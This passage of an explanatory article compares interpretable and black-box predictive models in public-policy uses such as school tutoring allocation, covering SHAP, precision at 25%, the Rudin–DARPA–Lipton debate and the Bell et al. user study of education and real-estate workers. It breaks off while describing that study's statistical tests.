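# Interpretable and black-box models in public-policy decisions: which ones people understand

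## The models, the explanations and the people who use them

Public agencies use predictive models to decide where to direct limited help or scrutiny: which pupils get tutoring, which jobseekers get extra counselling, and which houses the tax assessor visits. A predictive model here is a rule that a computer fits to past records and applies to new cases. It takes facts about a case, known as inputs or features, and produces a score.

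An interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, a short linear formula or a points score, is simple enough for a person to read directly. People can't read a black-box model directly, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Many people assume that staff will understand interpretable models better.

### A district with 250 tutoring places

A hypothetical school district has 1,000 pupils and enough money to tutor 250 of them. All its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A model scores each pupil's risk of failing the final year, a computer sorts the pupils from highest to lowest risk, and a school counsellor reviews the top of the list and decides who gets a place. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with education and real-estate workers that used a similar situation. One half concerned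 tutoring for up to 25% of pupils, and the other concerned tax inspections for up to 25% of houses.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, draw on more than a hundred projects and report that most policy uses of machine learning leave the final decision to a person. This "action-taker" accepts or overrides the model's recommendation for each case, then chooses the kind of help. Suppose a school counsellor knows that one pupil's bad grade came from a term in hospital. Whether she should move him down the model's list depends on how much that grade affected his score, so she needs some understanding of what the model does.

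Nevada does something close to this statewide. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program from the company Infinite Campus turns about 70 data points on each pupil, such as grades, attendance, behaviour and economic stability, into a score for the chance of graduating on time. Pupils in the lowest fifth count as at risk, and each pupil funded in that category brought in an extra $3,294 in fiscal year 2025. The algorithm is secret, according to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. The Nevada Independent, which put the number of factors in the score at 75, reported that some principals did not know what they were and so might not be entering the data the score depends on.

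### Three ways to score one pupil

Ana, a pupil in the imaginary district, has a first-year grade of 7 out of 20, one failed course and 2 absences. The district averages are a grade of 12.8, 0.1 failed courses and 6 absences.

A linear formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

risk score = 0.80 − 0.05 × grade + 0.10 × failed courses + 0.01 × absences

Ana's score is 0.80 − 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.57. The counsellor can check the sum on paper. She can also see that with a grade of 12, the score would drop by 0.25, to 0.32. If the 250th-highest score in the district is 0.38, that is the cut-off, and Ana is above it.

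A decision tree sorts pupils through a series of questions. The first question in this one is whether the first-year grade is below 10. Ana's is, so the next question is whether she has failed a course. She has, which puts her in a group where 70% of past pupils went on to fail, so her score is 0.70. Pupils with a low grade and no failed course get 0.45. The counsellor can trace the path with a finger. Small trees are awkward for ranking because they produce so few different scores. If 120 pupils land in Ana's group and 180 in the next one, those 180 are tied for the remaining 130 places, and the district needs another way to choose among them.

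A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is grown on a different random sample of the past records, and each split can use only a random selection of the inputs. In the simplest version, every tree ends in "fail" or "pass", and the score is the share that end in "fail". For Ana, 290 of the 500 trees end in "fail", so her score is 0.58.

Everything in that forest is open to inspection. The counsellor could print all 500 trees and trace Ana's path through each of them, but this would explain little to her. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) consider this option in *Explainable AI for Trees* and call the decision path unhelpful for models made of many trees.

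The information on the counsellor's screen therefore depends on the model. Bell and colleagues gave every participant a description of the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, and a ranking of the features by importance. People with the linear model also saw its formula and cut-off, and those with the tree saw its diagram. The random forest came in two versions, one with a chart breaking down the individual prediction and one with nothing further.

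The line between readable and unreadable models is less clear than these examples suggest. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" in a way that makes it useful to someone, and adds that no single definition will fit every field. A large enough tree can be as opaque as a forest, since twelve levels of yes-or-no questions can end in 4,096 groups. A formula with 70 terms would also be hard to follow, even if Nevada published one. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. The Nevada score is proprietary, so it meets this definition whatever its form.

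### Feature importance and SHAP

When people cannot usefully read the model itself, an agency can still show them information about it, such as feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them overall. A common way to measure this is to shuffle one input's values among the pupils and see how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling first-year grades cuts the forest's correct predictions from 87% to 78%, while shuffling absences cuts them only to 86%, then grades rank above absences.

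This ranking can differ from the order of the weights in a formula. Failed courses have the largest weight in the district's linear formula, at 0.10, but grades matter more overall because pupils differ by many grade points and few have failed a course.

The chart for the individual prediction came from SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. SHAP splits one prediction into a contribution from each feature:

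prediction = average prediction + sum of the feature contributions

If the forest's average prediction is 0.23, Ana's chart might show 0.23 + 0.30 (grade) + 0.10 (failed course) − 0.05 (few absences) = 0.58. The parts have to add up to the model's actual output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

The contributions come from imagining that someone learns the facts about Ana one at a time. With no facts, the best guess is the average, 0.23. Learning her grade moves it to 0.51, and learning about the failed course after that moves it to 0.63. Take the same two facts in the other order and the steps are different: the failed course moves the guess from 0.23 to 0.31, then the grade moves it from 0.31 to 0.63. So the failed course is worth 0.12 in one order and 0.08 in the other, and the grade is worth 0.28 or 0.32. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders, which gives 0.10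 and 0.30. (Absences, to keep this short, take off 0.05 wherever they come.)

Lundberg and Lee proved that averaging over the orders, a rule from cooperative game theory, gives the only explanation of this additive form that satisfies three conditions at once. The first is local accuracy. The second is that a missing feature gets no contribution. The third, consistency, requires that if the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, the feature's contribution must not shrink. Computing the average by brute force is slow because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added input, and 33 inputs already give more than eight billion. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues later found a method that computes exact values for tree-based models in manageable time.

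In a linear formula whose inputs vary independently, each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. Ana's grade is 5.8 points below average, which adds 0.05 × 5.8 = 0.29 to her score. Her failed course adds 0.09 and her absences subtract 0.04. Starting from the average score of 0.23, the total is 0.23 + 0.29 + 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.57, the score the formula gave her.

Such a chart describes how the model reached its prediction, but it doesn't directly show a counsellor what would help Ana. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading contributions as causes. The +0.10 for the failed course does not mean that retaking it would lower her real risk by ten points. They also point out that the standard ways of treating a fact as "not yet known" give different contributions when inputs depend on one another, as grades and absences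 surely do. The numbers therefore depend partly on a technical choice that the person reading the chart will rarely hear about. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) makes a blunter criticism, using the example of a predicted mortality rate of 4 split into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. It calls this a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction if the person who gets the four numbers is given no reason to accept them or to think that adding them makes sense.

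### Local and global explanations

A SHAP chart explains one prediction (a local explanation), while a feature-importance ranking describes the model as a whole (a global explanation). The two can disagree without either being wrong. Ben, for example, has a grade of 15, no failed courses and 30 absences. His chart might read 0.23 − 0.12 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.35, with absences making by far the largest contribution, even though grades rank first for the district. A counsellor who has only the ranking could easily guess that Ben's score depends mostly on his grades.

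A formula or a small tree is a global description that also gives local answers, but the reader has to put in the pupil's values to get them. Conversely, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues combine the local explanations for every case in a dataset into a picture of the whole model, which can show a rare but severe risk factor that an overall ranking would hide.

### Precision at 25%

The district also has to know whether the model picks the right pupils. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor guide to this. If 230 of the 1,000 pupils are going to fail, a model that predicts a pass for everybody is right 77% of the time but doesn't identify any pupils to tutor.

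Precision at 25% is the share of true cases among the quarter of the population that the model ranks highest, which here means the pupils who would get a place. If 175 of the 250 top-ranked pupils would have failed without help, precision at 25% is 175/250 = 0.70. Choosing 250 pupils at random would give about 0.23. A perfect ranking would give 0.92, because there are only 230 true cases to fill 250 places. The random forest that Bell and colleagues trained on Portuguese school records also scored 0.70, against 0.20 for a baseline model.

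Agencies with fixed budgets care about this number because it matches the decision they face. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a mental-health outreach team that could take on only 200 people at a time and a housing inspectorate that could visit around 300 buildings a month. For teams like these, how the model performs further down the list doesn't matter. A model with middling precision can still be very useful. In another of their examples, 5% of homes have a lead hazard, and inspectors using a model whose picks are right 30% of the time would find six times as many hazards as they would by visiting homes at random.

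Some researchers prefer to measure the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, as *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) does. In the district, that share is 175/230, or 0.76. As long as the number of places and the number of true cases stay fixed, this measure and precision rank competing models in the same order, because each divides the number of pupils in need who get a place by a constant. The two measures can move in opposite directions if the district buys more places. Going from 250 to 400 would reach more of the pupils who need help but would almost certainly lower precision.

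### Interpretability and explainability

From here on, a model is called interpretable if its form is one a person can read, such as a formula or a tree. Bell and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can accurately predict and understand a model's output. Looking at the district's formula is enough to establish whether it is interpretable, but finding out whether it is explainable to the counsellor requires testing her. The result could differ for a statistician.

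Other authors use the terms differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat the two words as synonyms. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, 7 of 15 participants thought the words were interchangeable. Official definitions also conflict. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, ties explainability to the mechanisms inside a system and interpretability to the meaning of its output, while a 2020 technical report from the international standards body ISO defines them nearly the other way round. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues argue that boosted trees (another kind of many-tree model) can be more interpretable than a linear formula, because a linear formula fitted to curved relationships starts giving weight to irrelevant inputs.

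Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as a property of a model, namely the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. This definition combines the model's form with the reader's success, so anyone who adopts it can no longer ask whether that form leads to that success. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, separates the two and calls the recipient's understanding "an empirical question", which making a model visible does not settle.

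The district could give its counsellor the formula, the tree, or the forest with or without a SHAP chart. It wants to know which would best help her predict what the model will do with the next pupil on the list and explain why.

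## Three views of what makes a model understandable

Researchers would give the district three pieces of advice. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would recommend the formula or the tree, because the counsellor can read them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme to find ways to explain the best-performing models while keeping their accuracy. For the district, that would mean something like the forest with a SHAP chart. A team at Microsoft Research would want to test how well counsellors do with each version before recommending one.

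### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's best-known argument is about fidelity, which is how closely a post-hoc explanation matches what the model does. An explanation with perfect fidelity would give the same output as the black box in every possible case. If people could follow that explanation, it would itself be an interpretable model, and the agency could use it instead of the black box. If the agency still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it in some cases, so Rudin concludes that "explanations must be wrong".

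Rudin argues that even a small amount of error in the explanations matters. Suppose the district trains a small tree to imitate its forest, and the two agree on 90% of pupils. The tree then misdescribes the forest for 100 pupils out of 1,000. On Rudin's argument, a counsellor who can't tell which 100 can't trust any of the explanations, and so can't trust the forest either.

The counsellor could catch these 100 by comparing outputs. If the forest flags a pupil and the small tree doesn't, she knows that the tree doesn't explain the forest's decision about him. But comparing outputs doesn't help when the two models reach the same output for different reasons, as in Rudin's main example from criminal justice.

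COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary score that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the COMPAS scores of thousands of people, using their age, criminal history, gender and race. Race had a statistically significant weight, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that the weight describes ProPublica's formula, which need not use the same inputs as COMPAS. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, add that COMPAS seems to follow a curve with age, and that they find no evidence for ProPublica's claim once the analysis allows for the curve. A straight line fitted to a curve is too high at some ages and too low at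 others. If one racial group is younger on average than another, the weight on race can reflect those errors.

A model built to imitate another can reproduce most of its outputs while relying on an input that the original never uses. Rudin imagines a defendant reading "This model predicts you will be arrested because you are black" when the original model does not use race. She suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

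Rudin's own paper shows a limit of the COMPAS example. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and she thinks its documentation shows that it would be interpretable if published. The dispute with ProPublica is therefore about guessing at a hidden model. She notes in an appendix that people at least know which inputs a complicated but public forest uses, so the district's parents could find out whether race was among them.

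An explanation can also be accurate but give too little information. Rudin uses the example of a heat map that marks the parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. For a picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Someone who sees only the husky map might feel reassured, but the map doesn't show why the classifier chose "Siberian husky" over "transverse flute".

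### What a readable model lets people check

The other half of Rudin's argument is about what people can do when they see the model itself. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a published formula, they could see that the input was missing. Seeing the formula also helps the school counsellor with the boy who spent a term in hospital. The district's formula takes 0.05 off the risk score for each grade point, so she can work out how much his bad term added.

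Readable models also tend to have fewer inputs, so there are fewer chances to enter something incorrectly. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and people enter them by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether people got bail.

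Her alternative to COMPAS has three rules, which a computer program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. A defendant could check the inputs and apply the rules without help, and could also object to a rule, such as the first one for its use of sex. When something goes wrong with a black box and its explanation, the developer has two models to troubleshoot, which Rudin and Carlson call "double trouble". They accept that explanations can be useful. Sometimes an explanation makes it obvious that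 an image classifier was looking at the wrong part of the picture.

### Why Rudin expects simple models to be accurate

Rudin says that readable models usually aren't much worse at predicting than black-box models, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. All this would be less persuasive if they were. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the latest version of her theoretical reason for the claim.

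Whether a pupil fails depends partly on things that no school record contains, such as an illness next spring or a change at home. No model can predict that part, so many different models end up with nearly the same error rate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set of nearly equal models is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes some simple ones. The argument requires that outcomes be noisy enough and that simple models can come close to the accuracy of complicated ones. It doesn't apply to recognising objects in photographs, where the right answer doesn't depend on chance and complex neural networks perform best.

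Even where a simple and accurate model exists, someone still has to find it. Rudin writes the search as a matter of making the following total as small as possible:

share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

For a tree, size can mean the number of groups at the ends of its branches. The number λ (lambda) sets how much extra error the analyst will accept to have one group fewer. In an invented example with λ = 0.01, a tree with 5 groups gets 20% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Another tree has 12 groups and gets 16% wrong, for a total of 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. The smaller tree is better by this measure because its total is lower. Finding the best of all possible trees is computationally hard. Older methods choose one question at a time and can end up with 200 conditions where 5 would have done as well.

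Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can be hard to build. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers. Software has made this much easier (CORELS took under a minute on the Florida data), but many organisations have no analyst with the right training. The analyst also has to decide what counts as interpretable in their field, since Rudin calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion". A short list of inputs suits a school or a court, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but a short list of pixels would explain nothing about a photograph. She thinks the effort is worth it when a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom or health.

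She also wants governments to push organisations to make that effort. One proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

Other researchers still argue her case strongly. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) claims that the structure of models such as decision trees and linear regression gives "lossless explanations". *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes post-hoc explanations as approximations of a system's outputs, produced by a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". The claim of no formal connection is too strong for SHAP, whose contributions must add up to the model's actual output.

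### The accuracy curve and the case for explaining black boxes

DARPA started from the opposite belief about accuracy. In August 2016 it invited research teams to apply for funding. The announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, while the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, are less accurate. DARPA illustrated this with a graph in which explainability falls as accuracy rises.

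The idea predates DARPA's graph. Breiman, who developed random forests, wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, collected later versions of the curve and found that they largely agreed on the order of the models. From most accurate and least explainable to least accurate and most explainable, the order was deep neural networks, models that combine many smaller ones (such as random forests), support vector machines (which separate cases with a boundary), single decision trees, and linear regression. Their sources for the curve include Rudin, who had reprinted DARPA's graph to criticize it as fictional.

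Rudin objected that DARPA's graph had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubted that anyone could fairly compare a tree-building method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. DARPA staff members Gunning and Aha called the graph "notional" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019, rather than presenting it as a measurement. Herm and colleagues add that nobody had checked the graph's ranking of models by explainability with the people who use them. When they did, the drop in explainability looked much less gradual.

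The case for DARPA's approach, however, requires only that the best model is sometimes a black box, whatever the exact shape of the curve. Suppose the district's forest has a precision at 25% of 0.70 and its tree has 0.66. If the district picks the tree so that its counsellor can read it, ten more of the 250 places go to pupils who would have passed anyway, and ten pupils who needed tutoring go without.

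DARPA also considered the history of AI. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps that programmers could print out as an explanation, but these systems were expensive to build and failed on real-world problems. The methods that succeeded were more opaque, so giving them up to get explanations looked like a return to what had failed. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, describes its core goal as making cutting-edge models usable without sacrificing their performance.

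Post-hoc explanation seemed to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because an agency could train the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards. DARPA used the term "model induction" for working out an explanation from a model's inputs and outputs, and liked that this could be done for almost any model. DARPA also funded work on interpretable models and on making neural networks easier to explain from the inside. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) expresses the widely shared hope that better explanation methods would strike a balance between performance and understanding.

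### Whether an imperfect explanation can still help

Someone who takes this approach has to answer Rudin's fidelity argument. The fullest recent attempt is *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by the philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025). They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes the explanations useless.

One reason Hatherley and colleagues give for valuing post-hoc explanations is that people already rely on similar ones. A doctor who explains a diagnosis is probably not reporting the mental process that produced it, but patients and colleagues still find the explanation useful. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues value "functional understanding", which includes being able to predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. They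 cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations made people better at this.

Ana's SHAP chart illustrates where the two sides disagree. The chart is right about her score, since her contributions add up to 0.58, exactly the forest's output. But it doesn't let the counsellor work out what the forest would give a pupil with a grade of 8 instead of 7. Rudin's argument proves that the chart can't replace the forest. Hatherley and colleagues care about whether a counsellor who has seen fifty such charts can guess what the forest will do with the next pupil, which Rudin's argument doesn't rule out.

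Hatherley and colleagues' comparison with human experts has a weakness. A colleague can question a doctor, and a doctor who keeps giving bad reasons may lose people's trust, but a chart gives people less basis for judging it. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained image models, and other work showing that empty explanations can win about as much trust as genuine ones. They conclude that post-hoc explanation is not a "silver bullet" and that explanations need support from other information, such as how reliable the model is and what data went into it.

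*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a newer defence of black boxes with explanations, tries to measure what an explanation leaves out. It builds predictors from the explanations and compares them with the original models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random false one. The black box scored 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input scored 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations scored 0.895. The paper leans towards the black box with explanations, because the interpretable model predicts slightly worse and the explanations convey almost as much about the task. The result is good evidence that the explanations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether a counsellor can extract it, since a computer built the predictors.

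### Lipton's objection to ranking models by type

Several years before that exchange, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton questioned the ranking on which the curve is based. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three meanings of the term.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if someone could explain in words what each input, weight and step means. Algorithmic transparency concerns the method that produced the model, for example whether that method is certain to reach a single best solution.

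A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A formula with 70 inputs needs 70 multiplications. A small neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, needs only eight if it has three inputs and two intermediate sums, so a person would calculate its result faster by hand. But each of the formula's 70 weights belongs to a named input, while the network's intermediate sums may not correspond to anything a counsellor would recognise. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that large ones may be harder to follow than a compact network.

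He added that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path through it. A counsellor can trace one pupil's path through a twelve-level tree in twelve steps, but she could not keep the whole tree in mind. How readable she finds the tree may depend on whether she needs to explain one pupil's score or judge the whole model.

Named weights can also mislead readers, even with clear labels. In Lipton's example, the weight that links flu vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. And to match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs, which are hard to understand even though the formula is simple.

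Lipton was also wary of post-hoc explanations. He acknowledged that they let people interpret an opaque model without making it less accurate, but warned that a developer who adjusts explanations until users like them may end up with ones that are plausible but false. He compared this to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial or gender discrimination.

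Lipton's argument counts more against a crude ranking of models by type than against Rudin's position. She also rejects a tree with 200 conditions, which is why her methods penalise size. Neither of them settles whether a person who could in principle follow a small model, such as one with five rules, will actually understand it.

### The case for testing people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that only experiments can show what makes a model understandable. They use "interpretability" for roughly what Bell and colleagues call explainability. They describe it as "fundamentally human" and as a latent property, meaning one that nobody can set or measure directly. A pupil's mathematical ability is also latent. A teacher can't observe it directly, but she can change the lessons and mark the exam.

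A designer can change things such as the number of inputs, whether the formula is visible, or the layout of the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measure how such changes affect whether people can predict the model's output, whether they follow the model when that would help them, and whether they notice its mistakes. They expect a single change to affect these outcomes differently. In their experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, people who saw a simple formula predicted its outputs better but did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. In some of the experiments, people who could see inside the model were worse at spotting its large errors.

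On this view, the question "Is a decision tree understandable?" is incomplete unless the district specifies which tree, for which staff, on which screen and for what purpose. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Nalepa, 2024) applies this idea to users with different expertise. It reports interviews with 39 people from three groups, who answered questions about explanations of a model that separates edible from inedible mushrooms.

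*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested what it calls a "folk hypothesis", that people understand decision trees and logistic regression (a relative of the linear formula) better than neural networks. The results largely supported the usual ranking, but they gave no evidence that people were better at working out the output of a logistic regression than that of a neural network.

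Testing whether counsellors understand a model takes time and money, and a result from one group may not hold for another group or for next year's model. A legislator can more easily require agencies to publish a formula than require every counsellor to understand it. Rudin could also reply that a quiz for counsellors measures only part of a readable model's value, because if one statistician or journalist finds an error in a published formula, everyone benefits, including the people who never understood it.

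### The assumption that Rudin and DARPA share

Bell and colleagues observed that both sides of the argument about accuracy assume some types of model are more explainable than others. DARPA placed decision trees at the explainable end of its graph and described simpler models as "inherently more explainable". Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations". She and DARPA disagree about how much accuracy an agency gives up by choosing a decision tree, but both expect the tree to be easier to understand.

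Some researchers have tried to prove that certain models are more interpretable than others without testing any readers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about why a case got its result. By that definition, and assuming some widely believed conjectures in computer science, linear models and decision trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. The proof is useful for comparing how hard explanations are to compute, but it doesn't show how hard they are to understand.

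Neither Rudin nor DARPA held the assumption in its simplest form. Rudin's definition requires a model to be useful to someone or to respect what experts know about the subject, so a model's form is not the only thing that matters. DARPA planned experiments on users from the start. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning, like the school counsellor. Gunning and Aha wrote that researchers must judge explanations by how much they help such people. They also recalled that the early logical systems had failed to satisfy users even though their reasoning was visible, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not always a sufficient explanation. Yet they still drew the graph with the types of model already in order.

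Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reject the assumption. They treat a model's form as one of several things that might affect understanding, with an effect that could be large, small or negative. Bell and colleagues tested education and real-estate workers and found no statistically significant difference in explainability between interpretable and black-box models.

### Where the three views part

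The disagreement about tested understanding is the easiest to test by experiment. If Rudin is right that people can understand readable models without a separate explanation, counsellors with the formula or the tree should predict the next pupil's result better than counsellors with the forest. Hatherley and colleagues would expect an explanation such as a SHAP chart to close at least part of the gap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would not assume that there is a gap.

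Better understanding may not lead to better decisions. Rudin expects people who can see how a model works to catch its errors and combine its output sensibly with what they know about the case. Hatherley and colleagues think black boxes with explanations can help in the same way. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when it highlighted the relevant parts of an X-ray. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat predicting a model's output and correcting its errors as separate skills, so the district would have to test both.

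The district might reasonably accept slightly worse predictions from the tree if counsellors understand it much better than the forest. If they understand both equally well, even a small loss of accuracy would need another justification, such as making the model easier for outsiders to check.

That justification depends on who is owed an explanation. DARPA designed its programme for the person using the system. Rudin also considers the defendant whose score contains a typing error, and the outsiders who might discover it. Hatherley and colleagues write mainly about doctors, who have to justify their decisions to patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator asking why someone was refused a loan may need something quite different from what a data scientist needs to find a fault in the model. In the district, a SHAP chart might be enough for a counsellor deciding about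 Ana, while the parents of a pupil just below the cut-off might want to see the rule that put him there.

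## The experiment with education and real-estate workers

Bell and colleagues gave 336 people roughly the task that the imaginary school counsellor would face. Half worked in education and saw models that predict which pupils will fail. The other half worked in real estate and saw models that predict which houses will sell above a certain price. Each person saw one interpretable model and one black-box model. They predicted each model's output for a case, named the input they thought it relied on most, and rated how well they had understood it.

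The researchers' main finding was no difference in explainability between the two classes of model. This roughly describes the average scores on the two tasks, but it doesn't fit the ratings. Scores also differed widely between displays, which can't be seen from the averages.

### Portuguese pupils and King County houses

The education models were built from the records of 1,044 Portuguese secondary-school pupils in 2005 and 2006, with 33 facts about each pupil. They predicted whether a pupil would fail the final year, which meant a grade of 10 or lower out of 20. The housing models were built from 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, in 2014 and 2015, with 20 facts about each house. They predicted whether a house would sell for $645,000 or more. King County taxes homes on their market value, so a model like this could help a tax assessor decide which homes to inspect.

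Before the survey, Bell and colleagues removed zip codes from the housing models, where they had repeatedly been the most important input. This made the models easier to understand, since someone who sells houses in Ohio can't be expected to know which Seattle zip codes are expensive. Zip codes also correlate strongly with race, and using them to set taxes would raise the same concerns as redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

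The school records counted absences and failed courses over all three years of school, including the year whose result the model was supposed to predict, and the researchers couldn't correct this. A real tutoring programme wouldn't have those counts in time, so the models looked more accurate than they would be in use. This matters less for a test of understanding, because people have to predict the model's output rather than the pupil's result.

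The study doesn't cover criminal justice. Bell and colleagues considered only problems where they felt a well-tested model would be ethical to use, so they excluded scores like COMPAS. Their results therefore don't apply directly to Rudin's main example.

### Who took part and what they saw

The participants were adults living in the United States who spoke fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. The 168 people in the education group worked in primary or secondary schooling, and the 168 in the housing group worked in real-estate rental and leasing. The school staff were a reasonable match for the intended users of a tutoring model. The real-estate workers were a looser match for the intended users of the housing model, who were government officials and tax assessors. The published results cover 160 people in each group, and the researchers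 don't explain what happened to the other eight in each group.

Everyone received the ranking of inputs by importance, whether they saw the tree, the formula, or the forest with or without a SHAP chart. In the sample screens that Bell and colleagues reproduce, the rows of facts about a pupil also have darker shading for the more important inputs.

So even the "black box without SHAP" came with a global explanation, which showed readers which inputs the forest used and which ones it relied on most. The Nevada principals who didn't know what went into the state's risk score had much less information. The experiment compares readable models with a partly explained black box, so it can't show how people would deal with a model whose workings are secret.

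### Two tasks and two rating scales

In the output-prediction task, each person saw the facts about one pupil or house and predicted the model's classification. There were two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. In the important-feature task, the person saw a different pupil or house, along with the model's output, and chose which of five inputs most affected the model's outputs overall. Random guessing would be right one time in five.

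People then rated eight statements about the model on a five-point scale. Five statements measured whether people felt they understood the model, and three measured whether they found it confusing. Afterwards, they repeated the same steps with a model from the other class. A computer chose at random which model each person saw first, so practice could not systematically favour one class.

Each person made only one output prediction per model, which is very little evidence. Suppose a teacher sees Ana's record and has the district's formula. She could calculate the score of 0.57 and compare it with the cut-off, or she could just think that 7 out of 20 sounds like a failing grade. Both methods give the same answer, so her prediction wouldn't show which one she used. Bell and colleagues would reply that this doesn't matter much, because people can understand what a system does without understanding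 how it works, as they do with a television.

That reply works for pupils like Ana, where the model agrees with common sense. The counsellor most needs to understand the model when it disagrees with common sense, as it might for the boy who spent a term in hospital. The study had no control group of people who knew nothing about the model. Such a group would have shown how well people do with common sense alone. The researchers also used only four profiles. If one of them were a borderline case for the tree and an obvious one for the forest, it could affect the comparison, however many people answered.

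Participants spent an average of 8 minutes 50 seconds on the education questions and 10 minutes 14 seconds on the housing ones. They answered four task questions, sixteen rating items and four questions about their background, averaging less than half a minute on each, so it seems unlikely that many worked through the formula by hand.

### Interpretable models against black boxes

Everyone saw one model from each class, so Bell and colleagues could compare each person's results on the two classes. For the two tasks they used McNemar's test, which leaves out people who got the question right for both models or wrong for both, since their answers don't favour either class. If the two classes are equally easy, the remaining people should split about evenly between them. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the actual one if the classes are equally easy.

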